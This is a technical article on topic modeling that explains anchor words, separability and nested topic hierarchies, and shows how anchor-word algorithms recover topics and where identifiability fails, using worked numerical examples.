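# Anchor words, separability and nested topics

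## Topics, anchor words and three kinds of nesting

Topic modeling is a family of statistical methods for finding themes in a large collection of documents. The methods use only word counts, ignoring grammar and word order, and look for words that tend to appear in the same documents. A *topic* is a probability distribution over a vocabulary. For example, a topic about personal finance might give "account" a probability of 0.02 and "inning" a probability of zero. People name the topics afterwards, based on the most probable words in each.

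A document can mix several topics. Arora, Ge and colleagues, in *Learning Topic Models — Provably and Efficiently*, give the example of a news article about retirement-account legislation, which might be 0.7 politics and 0.3 personal finance. The model produces each word of the article by picking politics with probability 0.7 or personal finance with probability 0.3, then drawing a word from that topic's distribution. Topics can share words. For example, "account" can mean a bank account or a fictional account, so it can appear in both a finance topic and a fiction topic, usually with different probabilities.

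Two matrices describe the whole collection. The *word-topic matrix* A has a row for every word and a column for every topic, and each column is one topic's distribution. The *topic-document matrix* W has a row for every topic and a column for every document, and each column lists one document's shares of the topics. Their product

P = AW

gives the expected frequency of every word in every document. The entry for word i in document d is the sum, over all topics k, of A(i,k) × W(k,d). No entry is negative, and every column of A, W and P sums to one. (Papers also write β, C or Φ for A.)

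Real documents give only a rough estimate of P. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm for Separable Topic Discovery* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) analyzes a collection of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, averaging 298 words each, with a vocabulary of 14,943 words, so most words never appear in most articles. Much of the theory deals with this sampling noise. Another problem would remain even with unlimited text, and it is easiest to see if we suppose that P is known exactly.

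### Why many factorizations fit the same frequencies

Recovering A and W from P is a case of *nonnegative matrix factorization* (NMF), which writes a matrix without negative entries as a product of two such matrices with a chosen inner size K, here the number of topics. The review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) begins with why factorizations in general are not unique. For any invertible K by K matrix Q, the pair AQ and Q⁻¹W has the same product as A and W. Requiring nonnegative entries rules out many choices of Q, but often not all. The factors are *identifiable* when the data determine them up to the order and scale of the topics, which rarely matter.

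Different pairs of topics can produce exactly the same expected word frequencies. For example, over the words (account, 401k, senate), a personal finance topic might be (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a politics topic (0.5, 0, 0.5). A document that is 0.7 finance and 0.3 politics then has expected frequencies (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), and one with the shares reversed has (0.5, 0.15, 0.35). The topics (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) give the same frequencies if the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 in the first document and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second. The two documents' frequencies could even serve as the topics, with each document made up entirely of its own topic. With "account" fixed at 0.5, the first topic can give "401k" any probability from 0.35 to 0.5 and "senate" the remainder. The same range works for the second topic with "401k" and "senate" swapped.

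Donoho and Stodden gave the geometric reason in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003). The topics are the corners of a region that must enclose all the documents without extending into negative numbers. If every word has a positive frequency in every document, as in the example, the documents lie strictly inside the permitted space, so the corners can move.

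The most popular topic model, *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), has the same problem. It also assumes that each document's shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over lists of shares that sum to one. Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2024), in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms for Text Analysis*, show that LDA's parameters are still not identified, so the analyst's choice of prior affects the answer. In a possible example from Fu and colleagues, LDA fitted five topics to 1,683 news articles and spread the vocabulary of the 1998 White House scandal across several topics. Non-identifiability would produce mixed topics like these, but so could a fitting procedure that got stuck, and one run is not enough to distinguish the two.

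### Anchor words and separability

An *anchor word*, which some papers call a "novel word", is a word with positive probability in exactly one topic. The standard example, from Arora, Ge and Moitra's *Learning Topic Models — Going beyond SVD*, is "401k" (an American retirement account) for the topic of personal finance. A document that contains "401k" must be at least partly about personal finance, because no other topic could have produced the word. *Separability* is the condition that every topic has at least one anchor word. Theorems often use a quantitative version, in which A is p-separable if every topic has an anchor word with probability at least p in that topic.

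The condition is weaker than it may seem. An anchor word need not be common, and Arora, Ge and Moitra note that a typical document may well contain none. They also note that a vocabulary has thousands or tens of thousands of words, while the number of topics is usually between fifty and a hundred, so only a tiny fraction of the words have to be anchors.

In the three-word example, separability identifies the original pair of topics, because only that pair has an anchor word for each topic. Every other pair either gives both "401k" and "senate" some probability in both topics or leaves one topic without a word of its own. More generally, an anchor word's row of P is a scaled copy of its topic's row of W, and the recovery algorithms use this fact.

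Anchor words alone are not enough to identify the topics. Suppose both documents were half finance and half politics. Then the topics (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), in equal shares, would fit just as well, and each has an anchor word too. The documents must also mix the topics in different proportions. Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, state the usual requirement that W have rank K, meaning that no topic's row of shares is a weighted sum of the others' rows.

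Separability is also an empirical assumption that can be false. *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models* (2025) proves that a statistical test can detect the absence of anchor words, so an analyst cannot treat the assumption as just a convention for choosing among equivalent answers.

The idea came from remote sensing. A hyperspectral camera records a spectrum of light at each pixel, which is a mixture of the spectra of the materials on the ground there. Analysts trying to recover the materials noticed that some images have pixels showing only one. The pure-pixel assumption is that each material has at least one such pixel. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012) describes this assumption as computationally convenient but strong, and says it may fail in many datasets. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) reports that methods for extracting the materials still commonly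 rely on it. If materials correspond to topics and pixels to documents, a pure pixel is a document with a single topic. The pure-pixel assumption is therefore a condition on W, while the anchor-word assumption is a condition on A. Transposing P swaps the roles of W and A, so the same mathematics covers both assumptions.

Donoho and Stodden applied the condition to NMF in 2003, for images composed of movable parts. They required each part, in each of its positions, to have a pixel that nothing else lights up, and they required the dataset to contain every combination of positions. In *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011), Arora, Ge and colleagues dropped the second requirement and gave an algorithm that finds a separable factorization in polynomial time, although NMF in general is NP-hard. Arora, Ge and Moitra extended the method to topic models in 2012, where the input is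 a short sample of words from each document rather than P itself.

### Three ways for one topic to sit inside another

People organize subjects in trees. Baseball and hockey are kinds of sport, so it is natural to want a model with a topic for each of the three. But "baseball is part of sport" can mean at least three different things about A and W, and each affects anchor words differently. A topic's *support* in A is the set of words with positive probability in that topic. Its support in W is the set of documents in which it appears.

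**Inherited vocabulary.** The child topic uses every word that its parent uses, plus words of its own. An article about baseball uses the words "game" and "team", as other sports articles do, and also "inning". The parent's support is contained in the child's, so the parent cannot have an anchor word.

**Mixture parent.** The parent's distribution is a weighted average of its children's, with a positive weight on each. Sport, for example, could be an average of baseball and hockey. The parent then uses every word that any child uses, so the children lose their anchor words as well. The columns of A are also linearly dependent, which Arora, Ge and colleagues had objected to in 2011 on separate grounds. When topics are linearly dependent, some possible document has two explanations that share no topic. If sport is an even average of baseball and hockey, a document purely about sport has the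 same expected word frequencies as one that is half baseball and half hockey.

**Nested use.** Every document that uses the child also uses the parent. This condition restricts W but not the words of the topics. Donoho and Stodden encountered it in their test images, 256 stick figures with a fixed torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. The torso has its own pixels, but it appears in every image, so every image that contains a given limb also contains the torso. NMF software recovered the sixteen limb positions but not the torso, and it left what they call ghosts of the torso on several limbs. This can happen because every image shows the left arm in exactly one position, so a factorization can attach the torso to all four left-arm positions and reproduce every image without a separate torso.

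None of the three implies another. Hierarchical LDA, the model of Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007) in *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies*, has nested use by construction. It arranges topics in a tree, assigns each document one path from the root downward, and lets the document draw its words from all the topics along that path. Every document therefore uses the root, and every document that uses a lower topic uses all the topics above it. But the model draws each topic's word distribution separately, from the same Dirichlet distribution, and gives a child no tendency to resemble its parent. Blei and colleagues stress that internal nodes "are not summaries of their children". They fitted the model to 536 abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, and function words such as "the" and "of" collected at the root while the areas of computer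 science appeared below, with different high-probability words at each level. (Strictly, a Dirichlet draw gives every word some positive probability, so "uses" has to mean here that the probability is more than negligible.)

Nested use does not require each document to follow a single path. An article comparing baseball with hockey can use the sport, baseball and hockey topics together, which is nested use but follows two paths. *A Nested HDP for Hierarchical Topic Models* (Paisley, 2013) relaxes the one-path restriction by letting each word follow its own path down the tree.

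Nested use can occur with either of the other two kinds of nesting. Inherited vocabulary and a mixture parent can both occur in one tree, at different levels. They cannot both hold between the same parent and child, because a child has no words that its parent lacks if the parent is an average that includes it.

### A running example

Four words and three topics are enough to work most of this through:

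| Word | Sport | Baseball | Hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| game | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| team | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| inning | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| puck | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Inning" has positive probability only in the baseball topic and "puck" only in the hockey topic, so each is an anchor word. "Game" and "team" occur in both of these topics and in the sport topic. They are the only words in the sport topic, so it has no anchor word.

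This is inherited vocabulary. Sport is not a mixture parent, because any average of baseball and hockey puts half its probability on "inning" and "puck" together, and sport puts none there. The even average is (0.3, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25). If that were the parent, "inning" and "puck" would stop being anchor words, because the parent would use them too.

Whether use is nested depends on the documents, not on A. A document that is 0.4 sport and 0.6 baseball has expected frequencies (0.42, 0.28, 0.3, 0). Use is nested if every baseball or hockey document also has some share of sport, as this one does. If even one document is wholly about baseball, use is not nested.

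In the April 2012 draft of *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra gave "soccer" as a possible anchor word for "sports". The example works until a finer model gives soccer its own topic. The word then has positive probability in that topic, so it can no longer be an anchor for sports. Ding and colleagues cite a proof that topics drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution are almost certain to be approximately separable if the vocabulary is large enough relative to the number of topics. This suggests that anchor words should be plentiful in general, but the proof assumes independent topics, and a child topic that takes over its parent's vocabulary is not independent of its parent.

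So the example has three topics and two anchor words. Sport is still a well-defined distribution, and some documents may be entirely about it. An algorithm set to find three anchor words will still return three topics, but it is not obvious what the third will be, or whether sport can be identified from P at all.

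## How anchor-word algorithms recover topics

An algorithm could find the anchor words directly from the rows of P if it had the exact matrix, but real documents are too short to give more than a rough estimate of P. In *Learning Topic Models — Going beyond SVD*, Arora and colleagues instead use pairs of words, averaged over the whole collection, which works even if each document has only two words. The method recovers A but not W, because a short document contains too little information to determine its own topic shares, even when A is known.

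The original algorithm found the anchor words and then reconstructed the topics from them, but it was too slow for real collections. In *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012) kept these two stages and made both much faster.

### Counting pairs of words

The *word co-occurrence matrix* Q has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Its entry Q(i,j) is the probability that, if we pick a random document and then two of its words at random, the first word is i and the second is j.

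Under the topic model, each of the two words comes from some topic. The probability that the first comes from topic k and the second from topic l is the product of the two topics' shares, averaged over documents. These averages form the *topic co-occurrence matrix* R = E[WWᵀ]. Given the two topics, the words are independent draws from the corresponding columns of A, so

Q = ARAᵀ.

Estimating Q requires only word counts. If a document has D words, including nᵢ occurrences of word i and nⱼ of word j, it contributes nᵢnⱼ / (D(D − 1)) to Q(i,j) and nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (D(D − 1)) to Q(i,i). The estimate is the average of these contributions over all documents. Subtracting one avoids pairing an occurrence of a word with itself, which would bias the diagonal upward.

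As an example, take the words (401k, puck, year), a finance topic (0.5, 0, 0.5) and a hockey topic (0, 0.5, 0.5), with R = [[0.3, 0.2], [0.2, 0.3]]. A collection has this R if a tenth of its documents are purely about finance, a tenth are purely about hockey and the rest are even mixtures. Multiplying out ARAᵀ gives Q:

| First word | 401k | puck | year | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401k | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
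| puck | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| year | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each row total is the word's overall frequency.

### Why the anchor words are corners

Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of the second word given the first:

- 401k: (0.3, 0.2, 0.5)
- puck: (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)
- year: (0.25, 0.25, 0.5)

If we treat each row as a point in space, "year" lies exactly midway between "401k" and "puck". In general, when every topic has an anchor word, every word's normalized row is a weighted average of the anchor words' rows.

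To see why, suppose the first word is i. It came from topic k with some probability p(k | i). Once we know which topic produced the first word, the word itself carries no further information about the second. Therefore

p(j | i) = Σₖ p(k | i) × p(j | the first word's topic is k).

An anchor word of topic k can only have come from topic k, so its row is the last factor in the formula. The row of any word i is therefore a weighted average of the anchor rows, with weights p(k | i). These weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the anchor rows are the corners of a region that contains all the other rows. A word's position in this region gives the probability that it came from each topic. The row for "year" is halfway between the finance and hockey anchor rows, so the word came from each topic with probability 0.5.

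Each corner is a mixture of topics rather than a single topic. In the row for "401k", "puck" has probability 0.2, although its probability in the finance topic is zero. This happens because the second word can come from a different topic than the first. When the first word comes from finance, the second comes from finance with probability 0.6 and from hockey with probability 0.4, so the row mixes the two topics in those proportions.

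### Finding the corners

The original algorithm solved a separate optimization problem for every word in the vocabulary, to check whether an average of other words' rows could reproduce that word's row. Arora and colleagues replaced this with a greedy search, FastAnchorWords:

1. Choose the word whose row is farthest from the origin.
2. Choose the word whose row is farthest from the span of the rows chosen so far, meaning the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through those rows and the origin. Repeat until there are K words.
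3. Clean up by going through the K words in turn, replacing each with the word farthest from the span of the other K − 1.

In the example, "401k" and "puck" are equally far from the origin and slightly farther than "year", so the algorithm could choose either first. If it chooses "401k", "puck" is 0.14 from the line through the origin and "401k", while "year" is 0.07 from it. The algorithm therefore chooses "puck" next and finds both anchor words.

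The search works because an average of several points cannot be farther from a line or plane than the farthest of those points, so some corner is always at the maximum distance. Sampling error moves the points, so with real data the algorithm may return a near-anchor, a word that almost always comes from one topic but occasionally from another. Arora and colleagues prove that the errors do not build up from one choice to the next as long as the corners are far enough apart relative to the noise. Rare words cause the most trouble because normalizing their rows divides small, noisy counts by a small total, so analysts usually drop them in advance.

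The user has to supply K, and nothing in the search checks that the last word chosen is really an anchor.

### From the corners to the topics

For each remaining word, the algorithm finds the weighted average of the anchor words' rows that comes closest to that word's row. The weights are its estimates of p(k | i). Each word's problem has only K unknowns, and a computer can solve them for all the words in parallel. One version, RecoverL2, minimizes squared distance, and another, RecoverKL, minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

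Bayes' rule then turns the probability of a topic given a word into the probability of a word given a topic:

A(i,k) = p(k | i) p(i) / Σₘ p(k | m) p(m),

where p(i) is the total of row i of Q and the sum runs over all words m. For the finance topic, "401k" contributes 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, "puck" contributes nothing and "year" contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), the original topic. The same calculation for hockey gives (0, 0.5, 0.5).

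With A known, R follows from Q = ARAᵀ. For example, the entry of Q for "401k" with itself is 0.075, which equals 0.5 × R(1,1) × 0.5, so R(1,1) is 0.3.

The original algorithm recovered A by inverting the K by K block of Q for the anchor words. This gives the right answer when Q is exact, but it uses only K rows of Q and magnifies sampling errors, sometimes enough to produce negative probabilities. In tests by Arora and colleagues, the inversion failed altogether on 1,100 conference abstracts.

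### How many documents are enough

The main theorem of Arora and colleagues concerns the original algorithm. It guarantees, with high probability, an error of at most ε in every entry of A if the number of documents M is at least the larger of

C₁ × a⁴K⁶ log V / (ε²p⁶γ²D) and C₂ × a²K⁴ log K / γ².

Here V is the number of words in the vocabulary, D is the number of words per document, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Three other quantities describe how hard the topics are to recover:

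- **Anchor probability, p.** Every topic must have an anchor word with at least this probability in the topic.
- **Conditioning of R, γ.** Rescale the rows of R to sum to one, then combine them using weights, some of which may be negative, whose absolute values sum to one. γ is the smallest total absolute value that the result can have. It is zero if the rows can cancel out exactly. (The paper calls it a condition number, but larger values are better here, the reverse of the usual convention.)
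- **Topic imbalance, a.** This is the average share of the most common topic divided by that of the least common one.

In the example, p is 0.5 and a is 1. The rescaled rows of R are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Half the first row minus half the second is (0.1, −0.1), so γ is 0.2.

The first term is normally the larger of the two. Halving p multiplies it by 64, halving γ multiplies it by 4, and doubling a multiplies it by 16. The exponents are high because errors in Q grow at several steps of the calculation. The proof bounds the error in A by the error in Q times a²K³/(γp³). One factor of 1/p comes from adding up errors across a row, another from normalizing a row with a small total, and the third from the distance between corners, which may be as small as roughly γp. The error in Q shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so the number of documents needed grows with the square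 of this factor, which doubles all the exponents.

A hierarchy of topics can make each of the three quantities worse. A child topic that puts most of its probability on its parent's words has little left for its own. In the running example of sport, baseball and hockey, baseball gives "inning" a probability of 0.5. If that probability were only 0.05, and no other word were specific to baseball, p would fall by a factor of at least ten and the first term would grow at least a millionfold. If a parent has no anchor word, p is zero and the theorem provides no guarantee.

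Conditioning worsens when documents use a parent and child together in nearly fixed proportions. Suppose half the documents are 0.55 sport and 0.45 baseball, and the other half are the reverse. Then γ is 0.01, a twentieth of its value in the finance and hockey example, and this change by itself multiplies the bound by 400. Imbalance grows because a broad topic appears in many more documents than a narrow one. In a three-level tree where each topic has ten equally popular children, and documents on average divide their words equally among the levels, the root's average share is 1/3 and each bottom topic's is 1/300. So a is 100 and a⁴ is 100 million. The tree also has 111 topics, which matters because of the factor K⁶.

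These figures describe how many documents are enough for the proof, but the algorithm may need far fewer. The exponents also depend on the method of proof. For the practical version, Arora and colleagues derive a bound with lower powers of a and K but a higher power of 1/γ. One of its terms is proportional to 1/(γp)⁶, so halving γ multiplies that term by 64.

### Correlated topics

The proof uses the documents' topic shares only through R, so they need not follow a Dirichlet distribution or any other particular form. Topics can be correlated, as economics and politics are in newspapers, provided that R is well conditioned and A is separable. A competing method from the same year needs no anchor words but assumes uncorrelated topics.

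This freedom covers one kind of hierarchy. *Pachinko allocation* is a topic model that arranges topics in a layered network to describe which of them tend to occur together. In its usual form, only the bottom topics have word distributions, and each node above them is a distribution over the topics below. "Sport" in such a model would be a tendency for baseball and hockey to appear in the same documents, so it would not be a column of A and would need no anchor word. The algorithm can therefore recover the baseball and hockey topics, along with R. It cannot always recover the upper part of the network because, as Arora and colleagues point out, two different sets of pachinko parameters can produce the same distribution of topic shares.

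### The comparison with Gibbs sampling

When the practical algorithm appeared, a common way to fit LDA was Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws the topic of each word in the collection given the current topics of all the others. It can be slow, and no one had proved a useful limit on its running time. Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches and reported that the practical algorithm was at least ten times faster overall. On synthetic collections, RecoverL2 took between 33 and 50 seconds, while the time for a heavily optimized Gibbs sampler grew in proportion to the number of documents.

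To measure accuracy against known topics, Arora and colleagues fitted 100 topics to *New York Times* articles and generated between 50,000 and 2 million artificial documents from them. Gibbs sampling was more accurate on the smaller collections, and the anchor-word method on the larger ones. But the anchor-word method still made errors when they gave it the exact Q, as if it had unlimited data, because some topics had no anchor word. They report that only about 80% of the topics fitted by Gibbs sampling had one. When they added an artificial anchor word to every topic, the error with exact Q fell nearly to zero, although this was an easy case because each added word was as probable as the topic's most common word.

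To test the effect of correlation, the researchers divided the 100 topics into ten groups and made topics in the same group tend to occur together. Errors grew with the strength of the correlation and shrank with more documents. With the exact Q, the error was the same as without correlation. Correlated topics therefore required more data, but more data could not make up for the missing anchor words.

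On real articles the two approaches gave topics of similar quality. Gibbs sampling was slightly better at predicting the words of new documents. The most probable words in each anchor-based topic tended to occur together more often, but different topics shared more of these words. The 100 topics that RecoverL2 found in the *New York Times* include separate ones featuring the Dodgers, the Yankees and the Mets, each with "run" and "season" among its six most probable words. The closest Gibbs topic to all three is the same general baseball topic. FastAnchorWords looks for words that occur alongside an unusual mix of other words, and a team's name may well be one. Another of the 100 topics has "dog", "jump", "show", "quick", "brown" and "fox" as its top words, presumably from test messages in the news feed.

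### Later methods that keep the assumption

Later researchers found more accurate ways to locate the corners. In the practical algorithm, each word is a point with V coordinates, one for every word in the vocabulary, although the corners span only K − 1 dimensions. Ke and Wang (2017), in *A New SVD Approach to Optimal Topic Estimation*, reduce the noise by working in K − 1 dimensions. Their method, Topic-SCORE, rescales the matrix of observed word frequencies and computes its K leading singular vectors, which capture the main patterns of variation. It then divides the second and later vectors by the first, entry by entry. This gives each word K − 1 coordinates and cancels the effect of how common the word is. In the finance and hockey example, the three words lie on a line, with "401k" at 1.41, "puck" at −1.41 and "year" at 0 (or with the signs reversed).

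Anchor words are again the corners. To estimate the corners, Topic-SCORE groups the words into clusters, about ten times as many as there are topics, and picks K of the cluster centers. Averaging over a cluster is less noisy than using single words, but the algorithm could miss a topic's corner if the topic has only one or two anchor words and they end up in a cluster with other words. According to Ke and colleagues, if K is fixed and documents are long relative to the vocabulary, the error shrinks in proportion to √(V/(MD)), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. For shorter documents, the best possible rate was still unknown in 2024.

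Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp (2019), in *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models*, dropped the requirement to know K. Their method divides each entry Q(i,j) by the frequencies of both words, which gives the number of times more often they occur together than they would if they were unrelated. In the example the results are:

| | 401k | puck | year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401k | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
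| puck | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| year | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To test a word, the method finds the largest entry in the word's row and notes which columns contain that value. The word is an anchor if the words for those columns all have the same maximum in their own rows. "401k" passes because the largest entry in its row is in its own column. The largest entry in the row for "year" is 1, which appears in the "401k" column among others, but the maximum for "401k" is 1.2, so "year" fails. The method also groups anchor words by topic and uses the number of groups, here two, as its estimate of K.

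In simulations, Bing and colleagues found their method faster and more accurate than the 2013 algorithm, even though they gave the older algorithm the correct K. The older algorithm was also very sensitive to a wrong K. Bing and colleagues calculate that the error bounds in the earlier papers exceed the best possible rate by a factor of at least V^(3/2), which also suggests that the original theorem overstates how many documents are needed.

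To work without knowing K, the method needs an additional condition on W. When R is divided in the same way, using the topics' average shares, each topic's entry with itself must be larger than its entry with any other topic. Bing and colleagues describe this condition as mild, and it usually holds under a Dirichlet distribution, but a broad parent topic can violate it. Suppose that a tenth of the articles are half sport and half baseball, and that every other article is 40% sport and contains no baseball. Sport's average share is then 0.41. Its entry with itself is about 1.01, because its share hardly varies, while its entry with baseball is 0.5/0.41, or about 1.22. Even if sport and baseball each had an anchor word, sport's would fail the test and the method would miss the topic.

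## When children inherit the parent's vocabulary

If every word in the sport topic also appears in both the baseball and hockey topics, sport has no anchor word by definition, and neither more text nor a better algorithm can change that.

A parent topic needs only one anchor word, a word that no other topic uses. If neither baseball nor hockey articles contained "athlete", it could anchor sport. The same word must be missing from both children. If baseball lacked only "team" and hockey lacked only "game", neither child would inherit the whole vocabulary, but sport would still have no anchor word, because every word in its vocabulary would appear in at least one child.

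A topic without an anchor word might still be recoverable in some other way. Full inheritance is a more serious problem because several sets of topics then always fit the expected frequencies exactly.

### Why the data do not determine the child

Gillis and Rajkó (*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, 2022) prove that if a factorization is unique, no topic's support in A contains another's, and the same holds for supports in W. They note that researchers have rediscovered this condition several times. Pan and Doshi-Velez (*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, 2016) credit it to a 2014 paper by Huang and colleagues.

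The proof takes one line of algebra. Let a be the parent's column of A and b the child's, and let u and v be their rows of W. Together the two topics contribute au + bv to P. For any number ε,

au + bv = a(u + εv) + (b − εa)v.

The right-hand side moves a little of the parent out of the child's word distribution and into the parent's document shares. The new shares u + εv cannot be negative. The new word distribution b − εa is also nonnegative if ε is small enough, because every word in the parent's vocabulary has positive probability in the child. So the right-hand side is another valid factorization. To make the probabilities sum to one again, we divide b − εa by 1 − ε and multiply v by 1 − ε.

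In the running example, over the words (game, team, inning, puck), sport is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and baseball is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0). With ε = 0.1, baseball becomes about (0.27, 0.18, 0.56, 0). A document that was 0.4 sport and 0.6 baseball becomes 0.46 sport and 0.54 baseball, and its expected frequencies are still (0.42, 0.28, 0.3, 0).

Only the child's word distribution changes. The parent's column a is the same on both sides of the equation, though its document shares grow. Gillis and Rajkó make this precise with a version of the theorem for single topics: if the data determine a topic's word distribution, its support does not contain any other topic's support. Baseball and hockey fail this condition because their supports contain sport's. Sport meets it because its support contains neither "inning" nor "puck".

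### When the data determine the parent

Meeting a necessary condition does not guarantee that the data determine the sport topic. Gillis and Rajkó also give sufficient conditions for *partial identifiability*, in which the data determine some topics but perhaps not all. The question comes from chemistry, where analysts try to separate the spectra of the compounds in a mixture and can sometimes be certain of only a few.

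One of their theorems assumes that P has rank K and that some document is entirely about the topic in question. It also requires that the words the topic does *not* use be enough to tell the other topics apart, meaning that the rows of A for those words have rank K − 1.

Sport meets the condition on words because the two words it does not use, "inning" and "puck", have rows (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) in A, which have rank 2. So if at least one document is wholly about sport, every exact factorization into three topics includes the topic (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The sport document contains neither "inning" nor "puck", so every topic it uses must lack both words. The frequencies of "inning" and "puck" vary independently across the other documents, so at least two of the three topics must use these words. That leaves one topic for the sport document, and it must have exactly the document's word frequencies.

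Without such a document, the sport topic can move too. Suppose a collection has three documents, and the one with the most sport is 0.8 sport, 0.1 baseball and 0.1 hockey. Its expected frequencies, (0.54, 0.36, 0.05, 0.05), could serve as the parent topic, and those of the other two documents as the children.

Once the data determine one topic, that topic can sometimes help determine the others. Gillis and Rajkó show that an analyst can set aside the documents that contain all of the known topic's words and apply the same theorems to the rest. Under full inheritance, knowing the parent does not help with the children, because any document that uses a child contains all of the parent's words and is therefore set aside.

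### The residual model

The proof needs only a small ε, but the subtraction can go much further. Baseball is half sport:

(0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0) = 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1, 0).

Hockey is likewise half sport and half (0, 0, 0, 1). What remains of a child after we subtract as much of the parent as possible is its *residual topic*. Replacing both children with their residuals gives a different word-topic matrix:

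| Word | Sport | Residual baseball | Residual hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| game | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| team | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| inning | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| puck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix is separable. "Game" and "team" are now both anchor words for sport, although neither was before. To compensate, half of each child's share in a document moves to the parent. For example, shares of (0.2, 0.8, 0) become (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the expected frequencies are (0.36, 0.24, 0.4, 0) either way.

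If W has rank 3, only one separable model with three topics fits. Any topics that fit must then be combinations of the original three, and every such combination has "game" and "team" in the ratio 3 to 2, so the two words always appear in the same topics. For each topic to have an anchor word, one must be the only topic containing "game" and "team", another the only one containing "inning", and the third the only one containing "puck", which gives the topics in the table.

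An anchor-word algorithm therefore returns the parent intact and the children as residual topics. Suppose that a third of the documents have shares (0.2, 0.8, 0), a third have (0.2, 0, 0.8) and a third are wholly about sport. The normalized rows of the word co-occurrence matrix Q are then:

- game and team: (0.47, 0.31, 0.11, 0.11)
- inning: (0.36, 0.24, 0.4, 0)
- puck: (0.36, 0.24, 0, 0.4)

There are only three distinct points, so each is a corner. The search picks "inning", "puck" and either "game" or "team", and the recovery step produces the topics in the table exactly.

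The returned sport topic is correct, but the topic shares differ from those that generated the documents. Sport's average share rises from 0.47 to 0.73, and baseball's falls from 0.27 to 0.13. Someone using the output to measure how much of the collection is about baseball would get about half the original figure.

Other methods that assume separability give the same answer. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017) studies how to recover distributions when every sample is a mixture of them. It defines the *residue* of one distribution with respect to another as what remains after subtracting as much of the other as possible. Given two samples that mix two distributions, its algorithm takes the residue of each with respect to the other. Suppose one document is 0.8 sport and 0.2 baseball, with frequencies (0.54, 0.36, 0.1, 0), and a second has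 the shares reversed, with frequencies (0.36, 0.24, 0.4, 0). Subtracting a quarter of the second from the first removes "inning" and leaves the sport topic. Subtracting two thirds of the first from the second removes "game" and "team" and leaves only "inning", which is not the original baseball topic.

### Getting the full children back

An analyst who knew that baseball and hockey were each half sport could try to reverse the conversion. Each child's original share would be twice its residual share, and sport's original share would be its new share minus the two residual shares. Since shares cannot be negative, this works only if each document's new sport share is at least the sum of its residual shares. A document with new shares (0.6, 0.4, 0) converts back to (0.2, 0.8, 0), but one with (0.3, 0.7, 0) cannot be converted back. "Inning" makes up 70% of its words, while under the original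 topics even a document wholly about baseball would use "inning" for only half of its words.

The analyst would not usually know the fraction. In the collection above, the baseball topic could contain any share of sport from zero to 0.6 and still fit, so its word distribution could be anything from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.36, 0.24, 0.4, 0). The correct fraction, 0.5, is inside this range but can't be determined from the word frequencies. Adding a document wholly about baseball would lower the upper limit to 0.5, so the full child would be the topic with the largest share of sport that still fits. The residual would remain the one with the smallest share, zero.

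Sometimes the factorization is unique, so we cannot add any of the parent to a child and still fit the same frequencies. Gillis and Rajkó fitted every number of topics from 1 to 100 to a collection of 9,394 documents, using a fast method that assumes anchor words, and all the fitted factorizations passed their test for uniqueness. This is only weak evidence about the documents themselves, because the test applies to the fitted approximation, which is simpler than the original data. The data had a rank of at least 800.

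### When subtraction gives the parent an anchor word

The running example is unusually convenient because both children use "game" and "team" in the same proportions as sport does. In general, a child may use some of the parent's words heavily and others rarely. Whether the parent gains an anchor word then depends on the ratio

r(i, c) = A(i, c) / A(i, parent),

which compares child c's probability for a word i with the parent's. If we subtract λ times the parent from the child, word i keeps a probability of A(i, c) − λA(i, parent), before rescaling. This is negative if λ exceeds the word's ratio, so the most we can subtract is the smallest ratio among the parent's words. Gillis (2012), in *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing*, uses this largest subtraction to show that the alternative factorization can have a zero where the original had none. Katz-Samuels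 and colleagues give the same formula for the largest share of one distribution that another can contain, and show that the residue is unique.

After the largest subtraction, the word with the smallest ratio no longer appears in the child. It becomes an anchor word for the parent only if it has the smallest ratio in every child, and so disappears from all of them. An ordinary anchor word is the special case where all these ratios are zero.

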